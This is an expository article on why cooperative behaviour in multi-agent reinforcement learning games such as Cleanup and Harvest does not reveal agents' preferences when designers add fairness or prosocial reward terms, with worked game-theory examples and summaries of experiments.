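# Reading preferences from multi-agent reinforcement learning when the reward includes designer-added social terms

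## The problem: behaviour reflects the whole training reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number, its reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to take well-rewarded actions more often. Researchers use the method to study cooperation by watching whether agents learn to share a resource, do a chore that benefits everyone, or take less than they could. Agents in these studies often do cooperate. In many of the studies, however, the designers had added a term that rewards this kind of behaviour, so cooperation alone doesn't show that the agents are fair-minded or care about one another.

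The game Cleanup shows the difficulty. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) placed five agents on a grid with an apple field and a river. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and cleaning earns an agent nothing. Hughes and colleagues trained all five agents on a reward that took points away from any agent that was ahead of the others. In some of the trained groups, two agents regularly did the cleaning. An observer who saw them clearing waste while the others ate might conclude that the two cleaners care about the group. But the penalty is a plausible cause of the cleaning, and nobody could detect it by watching. The observer also can't infer different preferences from the contrast between cleaners and eaters, since the eaters had the same penalty in their reward.

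### Markov games and social dilemmas

In a Markov game such as Cleanup, every agent $i$ picks an action at each step and receives its own reward $r_i(s, \vec{a})$, which depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $\vec{a}$ of all agents. Together, $s$ and $\vec{a}$ also determine the probability of each possible next state. In Cleanup, the state covers where every agent stands, which apples are ripe and how dirty the river is. Each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells, so it acts on a partial observation.

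An agent's policy is the rule that gives, for each observation, the probability of each action. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the discounted return, the expected sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots \right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an apple collected 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one collected now.

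Since $V_i$ depends on what everyone does, an agent's best policy can depend on the other agents' policies. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so purely selfish players may end up at either.

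Hughes and colleagues extend this idea to Markov games with $N$ players. They sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare the payoffs. Write $c(k)$ for the average payoff of a player who cooperates while $k$ of the others do, and $d(k)$ for the payoff of a player who defects against the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- Universal cooperation beats universal defection: $c(N-1) > d(0)$.
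- Cooperating along with everyone else beats cooperating alone: $c(N-1) > c(0)$.
- Defecting beats cooperating, $d(k) > c(k)$, when few others cooperate (fear of exploitation), when many do (greed), or both.

In Cleanup and its companion game, Harvest, defection is also the best choice in the short term, but it causes damage later. This delay makes the games hard for a learning algorithm even apart from the conflict of interest, because the algorithm has to connect an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later.

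### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

In both games an apple is worth 1. Any agent can fine another with a beam, which subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. The rules provide no other rewards.

In Cleanup, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth slows in proportion to the waste and stops above the saturation level. Each episode begins just past that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning works only at short range (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*), so a cleaner has to leave the apples to the others. A selfish agent has some reason to clean if no one else will, since otherwise it gets no apples. Once others are cleaning, it does better by collecting apples.

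In Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two cells. The chance is zero with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. A group that strips an area bare therefore gets no more apples there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Harvest has no river to clean, so agents cooperate by leaving apples alone rather than by doing work as in Cleanup.

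To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues needed groups with a known number of cooperators. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and they added a small group reward to get the remaining agents to clean. So even the cooperators used to chart the original game's payoffs had learned from a modified reward.

### One game, two sets of payoffs

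The reward that an agent learns from can thus have two parts. The environment reward $r_i$ is the payoff set by the rules of the game, here apples and fines. A social term $f_i$ is a part that the designer adds and that depends on other agents' rewards or actions. The training reward is their sum:

$$u_i = r_i + f_i$$

Hughes and colleagues use a penalty for unequal outcomes as $f_i$, while McKee and colleagues use a penalty for deviating from a target split between an agent's own reward and that of the others. In both cases, training pushes the policy to increase the discounted sum of the total reward $u_i$, so a point lost to the penalty has the same effect on the policy as a point lost to a fine in the game. The equilibria that matter for the trained agents' behaviour are therefore those of the game with payoffs $u_i$, which may differ from those of the game without the penalty.

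Social psychologists had terms for this long before. In their 1978 theory of how people in relationships depend on each other, Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished the "given" payoff matrix from the "effective" one. The given matrix holds the outcomes that follow from the circumstances and each person's own needs and skills. The effective matrix holds the outcomes as each person values them after taking other things into account, such as the partner's feelings, and people act on the effective matrix. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) shows how the given matrix becomes the effective one, using the example of a couple, P and O, whose apartment needs cleaning. Each cell below gives P's satisfaction, then O's.

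| | Given matrix | Effective matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| Only P cleans | −6, 3 | −5, 0 |
| Only O cleans | 8, 2 | 6, 1 |
| Neither cleans | −1, −5 | 1, −4 |

On the given payoffs, P should never clean. If O cleans, P gets 8 by not cleaning and 3 by helping. If O does not clean, P gets −1 by doing nothing and −6 by cleaning alone. Whatever P does, O is better off cleaning, so in equilibrium O cleans alone. On the effective payoffs, O still always cleans, but P now gets 8 by helping and only 6 by not cleaning, so they clean together.

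To an outsider who knows only the given matrix, P seems to throw away 5 points for O's sake by picking up a broom. By the payoffs P acts on, P gains 2. Both descriptions are correct, but they use different payoffs. *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships* (Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues, 1997) treats sacrifice as a departure from given preferences, while holding that effective preferences guide what people do. In those terms, P makes a sacrifice and also does what P prefers, all things considered.

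McKee and colleagues apply the scheme to learning agents: the environment supplies the given payoffs, and the combined reward serves as the effective matrix. In Cleanup, the observer sees behaviour that the effective payoffs produced, compares it with the given payoffs, and mistakenly attributes the difference to the agent's character. The social term is a confound, a second cause that could produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't infer the agent's character from it.

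The same inference is much safer with couples. Borden reports that Kelley thought partners learn most about each other from acts that go against self-interest. This is reasonable, because P transforms P's own given payoffs into effective ones. For an agent in Cleanup, a designer wrote that transformation before training began. However, anyone with access to the training code can look up both sets of payoffs for an artificial agent, while Borden had to use questionnaires to estimate couples' payoffs.

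### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Somebody also chose the environment reward, for example by deciding that an apple is worth 1, so it would be a mistake to treat it as what the agent "really" wants beneath the social term. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) stresses that the reward function determines the problem a learning agent is trying to solve, and that the theory of reinforcement learning does not depend on where the reward comes from. The paper distinguishes the reward from external measures of success, such as a designer's goals or evolutionary fitness. The reward that does best by such a measure need not resemble it. In one of the paper's simulations, only time spent not hungry counted as success, yet every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst.

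*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which the best reward differed from the designers' goal. A simulated bird hunted for worms on a small grid and could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. The designers measured success by the number of worms eaten. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, fewer than the 61 or so that an agent moving at random found. With an added bonus for actions it had not taken recently, it ate about 409. That best reward gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, so it mostly rewarded exploration, which was not part of the designers' goal.

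Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define an objective reward for the designer and a separate internal reward for the agent, which the agent aims to maximise whatever its origin. They use "confounding" to mean assuming that the two are the same, which is narrower than the use above. Other papers make similar distinctions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function only as evidence of what its designer wants, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses separate symbols for the designer's preferences and the proxy that the agent optimises. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also allows the designer to observe more than the agent does, as when someone sees the whole Cleanup map while each agent sees only its own window.

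On this view, the fairness penalty in Cleanup is as much a part of the agent's objective as the apples are. Hughes and colleagues judged their groups partly by collective return, the members' total reward, but they did not train any agent to maximise it. They rewarded each agent for its own apples and fines, minus a penalty for inequality, and groups trained this way performed better than groups trained on apples and fines alone.

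The comparison with the bird has a limit. Sorg and colleagues found that internal rewards helped because their agents were weak planners. Once an agent could look eight steps ahead in a version of the worm task where the worm was visible, the plain reward for eating did just as well. A social term can compensate for weak foresight too, and Hughes and colleagues think theirs does, but it also changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In a game where defection is the selfish best reply, even a perfect planner would defect without the social term, so better foresight would not make the term redundant.

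### Three meanings of "prefers"

The statement that a cleaner prefers the others to have apples can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A claim that an agent prefers an outcome may mean that the training reward included a reward for that outcome. This "rewarded sense" of the claim concerns how the agent was trained, so reading the reward code is enough to establish whether it is true, without observing the agent.

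In the explanatory sense, the outcome is part of the objective that best explains what the agent does. Several objectives may fit the same behaviour. A cleaner's behaviour might fit an agent that gains when others eat, one that loses points for being ahead, or one that plans to come back and eat later. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this task as inferring a reward from observed behaviour. The inferred objective can also differ from the one written in the code, because learning is imperfect. For example, McKee and colleagues' agents acted somewhat more selfishly than the targets written into their reward.

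When people say an agent cares about others, they usually mean something stronger, that it has learned a disposition that carries over to new situations. Such an agent would look after the others' interests on an unfamiliar map, with unfamiliar partners, or when helping required something other than cleaning.

A social term in the reward function can establish a preference in the sense of what is rewarded without establishing a dispositional one. Training selects for policies that score well in the situations it includes, and many different policies may score equally well there. One cleaner may have learned something like a general aversion to being ahead, while another may have learned only to head for the river when it looks brown. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* argues more generally that a system that is itself an optimiser typically does not share the success metric of the process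 that produced it.

Removing a social term from the reward can show whether a behaviour depends on it, but only if the agents keep learning afterwards. *Value Internalization* (2024) describes agents in navigation tasks that received social feedback, modelled on a caregiver's, for a limited time. A standard reinforcement learning agent kept learning after the feedback ended and unlearned the behaviour that the feedback had taught it, so by this test the behaviour depended on continued feedback. If the designers instead stop all learning and then delete the penalty from the code, the cleaners in Cleanup will go on cleaning because nothing is left to change their policies. Their continued cleaning would therefore not be evidence of loyalty to the group.

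## How fairness and prosocial terms change a game: a worked example

The prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes, so the effect of a social term is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a player's environment reward is 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the partner's mirror them.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
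|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A selfish player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Defection is therefore dominant, since it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A social term may cancel the first gain, the second or both, and the resulting game depends on which gains it cancels.

### A penalty for unequal outcomes

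The penalty that Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people in laboratory experiments share money in some games and compete hard in others. For two players, the reward becomes

$$u_i = r_i - \alpha \max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own payoff and $r_j$ the partner's. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind and $\beta$ the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two aversions envy and guilt. In larger groups the formula averages each penalty over all the other players. In a Markov game the agents rarely earn rewards at the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of recent rewards instead.

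Fehr and Schmidt require $\beta$ to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than $\alpha$. A person with $\beta = 1$ would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A person who is behind and has $\alpha = 4$ would pay a dollar to make the other person lose 1.25.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection leave the players equal, so the penalty does not touch the 3 and the 1. In the other two outcomes the players are 5 points apart. With both weights at 0.6, the effective matrix is:

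| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | $0 - 5\alpha = -3$ |
| Defect | $5 - 5\beta = 2$ | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperation is at least as good as defection if $3 \geq 5 - 5\beta$, so the guilt weight $\beta$ must be at least 0.4. Against a defector, the condition is $-5\alpha \geq 1$, which no permitted envy weight $\alpha$ satisfies. Cooperating with a defector is worse for this player than for a selfish one, because the envy penalty is added to the lost point.

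The penalty has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) makes a similar change directly to the payoffs. It keeps three of them at 3, 1 and 0 and varies the payoff for defecting on a cooperator between 1 and 5. The game is a Stag Hunt when that payoff is below 3 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is above 3. In the worked example, a guilt weight of 0.4 lowers the same payoff from 5 to 3, the boundary between the two games.

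In a coordination game, a player's choice depends on what it expects the partner to do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives how confident an inequity-averse player must be. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the player with both weights at 0.6 cooperates when

$$3q - 3(1-q) \;\geq\; 2q + 1(1-q)$$

which gives $q \geq 0.8$. Without the envy penalty, $q \geq 0.5$ would be enough. So this player defects on a partner who cooperates seven times in ten, and an observer who saw only the defection might wrongly conclude that the reward contained no fairness term.

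The outcome also depends on the partner's reward. Fehr and Schmidt point out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if only one of the two players has a guilt weight above 0.4. But if the players move one after the other and the fair player moves second, it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so a selfish first mover gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first mover therefore cooperates, even though its reward has no social term and the game has no further rounds.

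### A weight on the partner's reward

A prosocial term adds the partner's reward, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the player's own:

$$u_i = r_i + w\, r_j$$

With a prosocial weight of 0.8, the effective matrix is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + 3w = 5.4$ | $0 + 5w = 4$ |
| Defect | $5 + 0w = 5$ | $1 + 1w = 1.8$ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives the player at least as much reward as defecting if $3 + 3w \geq 5$, or $w \geq 2/3$. Against a defector, the condition is $5w \geq 1 + w$, or $w \geq 1/4$. The second threshold is lower because cooperating with a defector reduces the player's own payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator reduces the player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3.

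Below 1/4 the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and above 2/3 cooperation is dominant. Between these values the game is Chicken, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other defects and defecting if the other cooperates.

A weight in the middle range can produce a coordination game instead of Chicken. In Hashidate's example, defecting on a cooperator earns 2, mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection 0 and cooperating with a defector −2. The threshold is 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so a weight of 0.5 produces a coordination game. The environment rewards thus determine whether a prosocial player with a moderate weight matches its partner or does the opposite.

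Papers also use different scales for the weight. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses $(1-a)\,r_i + a\,r_j$, so $a = 0.5$ counts both players equally. On the scale used above, equal weighting is $w = 1$, while $w = 0.5$ gives Chicken. The threshold of $w = 2/3$ becomes $a = 0.4$, the same number as the guilt threshold.

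The match follows from the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which reduces to $(1-\beta)\,r_i + \beta\,r_j$ when the player is ahead. This is a prosocial reward with $a = \beta$. When the player is behind, the formula becomes $(1+\alpha)\,r_i - \alpha\,r_j$, so the partner's reward counts against the player. A player with this penalty therefore behaves like an altruist when ahead and a spiteful player when behind, whereas an agent with a purely prosocial term values the partner's reward in both positions.

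A selfish partner that moves first can exploit a player whose prosocial weight is 0.8. If the partner defects, the player still cooperates, and the partner collects 5. Defecting against the inequity-averse player would earn it only 1.

These thresholds also depend on adding the rewards linearly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the prosocial weight to the logarithms of the payoffs, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Logarithms need positive numbers, so we add 1 to every payoff in the example, which doesn't change the linear thresholds of 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. With logarithms, the player cooperates with a cooperator from a weight of about 0.29 and with a defector only from about 0.63. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives a coordination game, whereas the linear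 formula gave Chicken.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine altruism and fairness in one formula:

$$u_i = \left((1-a)\, r_i^{\rho} + a\, r_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the linear prosocial reward, and lower values of $\rho$ favour equal outcomes. With $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 1$, the original payoffs give Chicken, because defecting on a cooperator yields 3.5 and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With $\rho = 1/2$, the first two values fall to 2.45 and 0.45, so matching the partner is better in both cases and the game becomes a coordination game. The weight on the partner is 0.3 in both games, so a report that gives only this weight would omit $\rho$, which determines the player's behaviour here.

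### Three rewards called social value orientation

Social value orientation, or SVO, expresses the trade between a player's own outcome and the partner's as an angle. Most SVO models are linear, according to Wei and colleagues. A common linear form is

$$u_i = \cos\theta \; r_i + \sin\theta \; r_j$$

At 0 degrees only the player's own reward counts, and at 90 degrees only the partner's does. For angles in between, dividing by $\cos\theta$ does not change which action is best and gives a prosocial weight of $\tan\theta$. The player cooperates with a cooperator only if $\tan\theta \geq 2/3$, an angle of at least 33.7 degrees, and with a defector only if the angle is at least 14.0 degrees. A player at 45 degrees weighs both rewards equally and cooperates whatever the partner does.

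McKee and colleagues use the angle as a target instead. They compute an observed reward angle, $\theta(R) = \arctan(r_j / r_i)$, which is 45 degrees if both players earn the same, 0 if the player earns everything and 90 if the partner does. In groups, $r_j$ stands for the average reward of the others. The player then loses reward in proportion to the gap between this angle and its target:

$$u_i = r_i - \kappa\, \left|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta(R)\right|$$

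With a target of 45 degrees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both hit the target exactly, so their payoffs stay at 3 and 1. The two unequal outcomes miss it by 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if $3 \geq 5 - 0.785\kappa$, which requires a penalty weight $\kappa$ of at least 2.55. Cooperating with a defector would require $-0.785\kappa \geq 1$, which is impossible for a positive weight. The target-angle player therefore defects against a defector, whereas the linear player at 45 degrees cooperates.

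The target-angle player cooperates with a defector only if its target is above 67.5 degrees, halfway between the angle of mutual defection and the angle of being exploited. At a target of 90 degrees, a penalty weight of 1.27 is enough. McKee and colleagues used penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.2, but their agents could incur the penalty at every step of a 1,000-step episode, so the thresholds from a single-round game do not apply to them.

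*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines the SVO term linearly but adds it to the player's own reward, so that reward counts twice. With the term at 45 degrees and a weight of 1, the player's own reward has a total weight of 1.71 and the partner's has 0.71. The ratio of the partner's weight to the player's gives a prosocial weight of only 0.41, which falls in the range for Chicken.

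| SVO of 45 degrees | Both cooperate | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Both defect | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 1.41 | Cooperation dominant |
| Target angle, penalty weight 3.82 | 3.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 | Coordination |
| Linear term added to own reward | 7.24 | 8.54 | 3.54 | 2.41 | Chicken |

"An SVO of 45 degrees" can describe an unconditional cooperator, a player that matches its partner, or one that does the opposite of its partner. A reader needs the formula and its weight to know which. The target-angle row also contains the same four numbers as the Fehr-Schmidt matrix with both weights at 0.6, although one designer would call the agent prosocial and the other inequity-averse.

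### A selfish player in the repeated game

A player with no social term may also cooperate if it expects to meet the same partner again. Under the strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Suppose the partner follows this strategy and the player discounts later rounds by $\gamma$. Cooperating in every round is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, so cooperation pays if

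$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

or $\gamma \geq 0.5$. Playing repeatedly can thus make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note.

Repetition leaves the payoffs of each round alone and changes what a whole strategy is worth. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted average payoffs per round are:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
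|---|---|---|
| Use grim trigger | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 1 |

This is again a coordination game. A guilt penalty produced one by making successful exploitation less rewarding. Here the immediate reward for exploitation is unchanged, but the player avoids it because of what would happen in later rounds.

### Three probes

Consider three players: an inequity-averse one with both weights at 0.6, a prosocial one with a weight of 0.8, and a selfish reciprocator that uses grim trigger as long as doing so benefits it. If each meets a partner who cooperates and will retaliate against defection, all three cooperate in every round, so we cannot distinguish them from this play, however much data we collect.

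Experimenters face a similar problem with people. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, observe that when mutual cooperation pays both sides the same, three motives predict the same behaviour: raising the total, equalising outcomes and helping whoever is worst off. To help separate these motives, they made the payoffs from mutual cooperation unequal in some games. People who would earn 4 from mutual cooperation cooperated more often when their partner would also earn 4 than when their partner would earn 6. This fits a dislike of inequality but not a wish to raise the total, which predicts more cooperation when the partner would earn 6.

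The same change distinguishes two of the three players here. If mutual cooperation gave the partner 5 instead of 3, the inequity-averse player would value it at $3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 1.8$ and would prefer to defect for 2, while the prosocial player would value it at 7 and keep cooperating.

Three other situations separate all three players without altering the dilemma's payoffs:

| Situation | Guilt weight 0.6 | Prosocial weight 0.8 | Selfish reciprocator |
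|---|---|---|---|
| Partner known to defect always | Defects (1 against −3) | Cooperates (4 against 1.8) | Defects (1 against 0) |
| Known last round, partner cooperates | Cooperates (3 against 2) | Cooperates (5.4 against 5) | Defects (5 against 3) |
| Splits 10 units with someone who has none | Gives 5 | Gives 0 | Gives 0 |

Each situation sets one player apart from the other two, so a single probe is not enough to identify all three.

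Pairing each player with a constant defector distinguishes the prosocial player from the others, but only if the others already know what their partner is like. Otherwise, a grim-trigger player cooperates in the first round and starts defecting only in the second.

In the last round, the selfish player has no future payoffs to protect. The timing of the announcement matters because two selfish players who knew from the start when the game would end would each expect defection in the last round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the partner can interrupt this reasoning. Duffy and Muñoz-García, in *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences*, show that a player who does not care about fairness may cooperate early in a finite game to pass as one who does, so cooperation in the earlier rounds can't replace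 the last-round probe. The probe also assumes that the player works out its best action. A program that mechanically followed the grim-trigger rule would cooperate to the end because its partner had not defected.

The third situation is what economists call a dictator game, since the recipient has no say. If the inequity-averse player gives $g$ units, up to half, it keeps $10 - g$ and is ahead by $10 - 2g$. Its reward is

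$$10 - g - 0.6\,(10 - 2g) = 4 + 0.2g$$

which rises until the split is equal. Beyond that point the player would be behind and lose from every further unit. The prosocial player's reward is $10 - g + 0.8g = 10 - 0.2g$, so it gives nothing. This is the same player that cooperates even with a defector, at a cost of 1. There its sacrifice brings the partner 4 units, while in the split each unit it gives up brings the recipient only one.

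These answers depend on the weights. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts an equal split only when the guilt weight exceeds 0.5, so a player with a weight of 0.45 would keep all 10 units, despite cooperating with a cooperator in the dilemma. A prosocial weight above 1 would lead a player to give everything away. None of the formulas in the table would predict a gift of 3 units, yet in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 per cent of people gave more than nothing but less than half. To account for such gifts, Fehr and Schmidt suggest a penalty that grows faster than the player's lead.

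The target-angle player at 45 degrees with a penalty weight of 3.82 has the same four payoffs in the dilemma as the inequity-averse player, but the two choose differently in the split. The target-angle player's penalty depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so it is 3 points whether the player leads by 10 or by 5. Keeping everything is therefore worth 7 to this player and an equal split only 5, so it gives nothing, while the inequity-averse player gives half.

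## What agents trained with fairness and prosocial terms did

The effect of a social term can be calculated by hand in a game with four outcomes, but only experiments can show it in Cleanup, because each agent has to find a good policy by trial and error while the others are still learning. In several experiments the agents cooperated, but in others a fairness term led agents to stop eating or to attack their neighbours.

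### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

The running totals that Hughes and colleagues use in their fairness penalty follow this rule for each agent $j$:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Each agent's total rises by 1 with each apple and then fades at a rate that depends on the setting $\lambda$. Every agent can see every total, and the penalty applies to the differences between the totals.

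The strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. That guilt weight looks too small to matter, since the one-round dilemma required at least 0.4. But the total fades gradually, so an agent pays for the same lead again and again. Suppose the total keeps 95 per cent of its value from one step to the next. An agent that eats an apple and stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 at that step, 0.0475 at the next, and so on. With later losses discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$, they add up to

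$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

Eating the apple thus adds 1 to the agent's reward and guilt subtracts 0.84, as a guilt weight of 0.84 would in a one-round game. Hughes and colleagues do not report $\lambda$, so the real figure could be higher or lower. It would be 0.4 if the total kept about 88 per cent of its value at each step.

In the Cleanup groups where two agents did the cleaning, all five agents had the guilt penalty. The penalty has to be common in the group to produce cleaning. A defector surrounded by defectors earns no more than they do, so it incurs no penalty. A guilty agent among selfish ones ends up cleaning for their benefit. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an eater does not make cleaning more attractive.

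In Harvest the pattern reversed. Guilt helped the group slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, so the apples lasted longer and the group ate more of them overall.

The envious agent fines others to reduce its penalty for trailing them, though an observer might think it is protecting the commons. If it trails one other agent by 10, it loses $5/4 \times 10 = 12.5$ points at every step. Fining that agent takes 50 off the target's total, which closes the gap, and 1 off its own. Losing that point increases its penalty by at most 3.75 per step, when it also trails the other three agents, so the fine still leaves it better off immediately. This holds whether or not the target was overharvesting, so a careful harvester with a large lead would make an equally good target.

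An observer could also misread the four selfish agents in that group. Their reward contained no social term, but they harvested more sustainably because a neighbour with such a term fined them. Hughes and colleagues also report that fines used up a huge amount of what the group had gathered. Each fine removes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples.

### Fairness terms that backfired

Mohamed and colleagues later got poor results with the same formula in versions of both games where every agent saw the whole map. In Cleanup, a strong guilt penalty made the agents stop eating, so the groups harvested nothing. Under the formula, an agent that had just eaten counted as far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. In Harvest, groups of seven had a mean collective return of −1,935, because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one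 another. The two teams used different learning algorithms, maps and group sizes, so comparing their results does not show what went wrong. Still, an inequality penalty alone is not enough to predict cooperation.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) examined agents that cannot easily earn equal amounts. In their Harvest game, five agents receive 0.5 per apple and five receive 1.5, and a beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. With the inequality penalty, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A measure of cooperation based on the number of apples each agent left uneaten would have ranked the motionless agents as the most cooperative.

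With the target-angle reward, the low earners became aggressive instead. Both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap in rewards. The difference disappeared after the researchers made three changes to the reward, one of which measured each agent's success against its own past range. A fairness term had produced the attacks in the original version, so an observer who inferred a hostile objective from them would have been wrong.

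### Gifts and delayed penalties

An agent that cleans the river in Cleanup also benefits from it, so self-interest could explain some of its cleaning. Hughes and colleagues built three smaller games that rule out this explanation. In these games, two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Starting position | Effect of the button |
|---|---|---|
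| Dictate apples | The left agent has all the apples | The left agent sends all its uneaten apples to the right |
| Give apples | The left agent has twice as many as the right | The left agent adds apples on the right at no cost to itself |
| Take apples | The left agent has twice as many as the right | The right agent destroys the left agent's uneaten apples |

A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the agents trained without a social term did not press them. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in both Give and Dictate. Envious agents pressed in Take, where pressing gained them no apples and left fewer for the other agent.

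The gifts in Dictate are the clearest evidence that the penalty changed what the agents were learning to achieve. The giver loses apples and the recipient cannot return the favour, so giving only lowers the giver's environment reward. The selfish agents played the same game without the penalty and kept everything, so the penalty caused the gifts. Giving depends on the designer's term more completely than any other behaviour in this experiment, although it would look like the best possible proof of generosity to someone who had not seen the reward code.

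The gifts are also some evidence of which social term the agent was trained with. An agent with a prosocial weight below 1 would give nothing away in Dictate, as in the split of 10 units, but it would press the button in Give, where helping doesn't reduce its own reward. An agent with a guilt term can eat some of the apples and then send the rest across.

Another experiment showed that the penalty also has a second role, which depends on its timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envious agents no longer policed Harvest effectively. The delay should have mattered little if the penalty worked only by making inequality less rewarding, since an agent would still have been penalized for its lead.

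Hughes and colleagues explain this by the long gap between a selfish act and its damage, which makes both games hard to learn. With a prompt penalty, the agent loses reward as soon as it pulls ahead, which serves as an early warning. A late penalty is as hard for the agent to connect with its cause as the shortage of apples.

So part of the cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest may come from agents learning the consequences of their actions faster, rather than from trading off apples against equality. Faster learning cannot explain the gifts in Dictate, because giving apples away never raises the giver's environment reward. The same penalty, written identically in the code, can change which policy is best in one game and mainly help agents find a good policy in another.

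### Populations with a target angle

The groups in these experiments had fixed members. McKee and colleagues instead trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents had the target-angle form of social value orientation and played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies permanently once agents eat its last apple.

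In some populations, all agents shared a target of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. In mixed populations, targets varied around a mean. Equality runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same.

| Population | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
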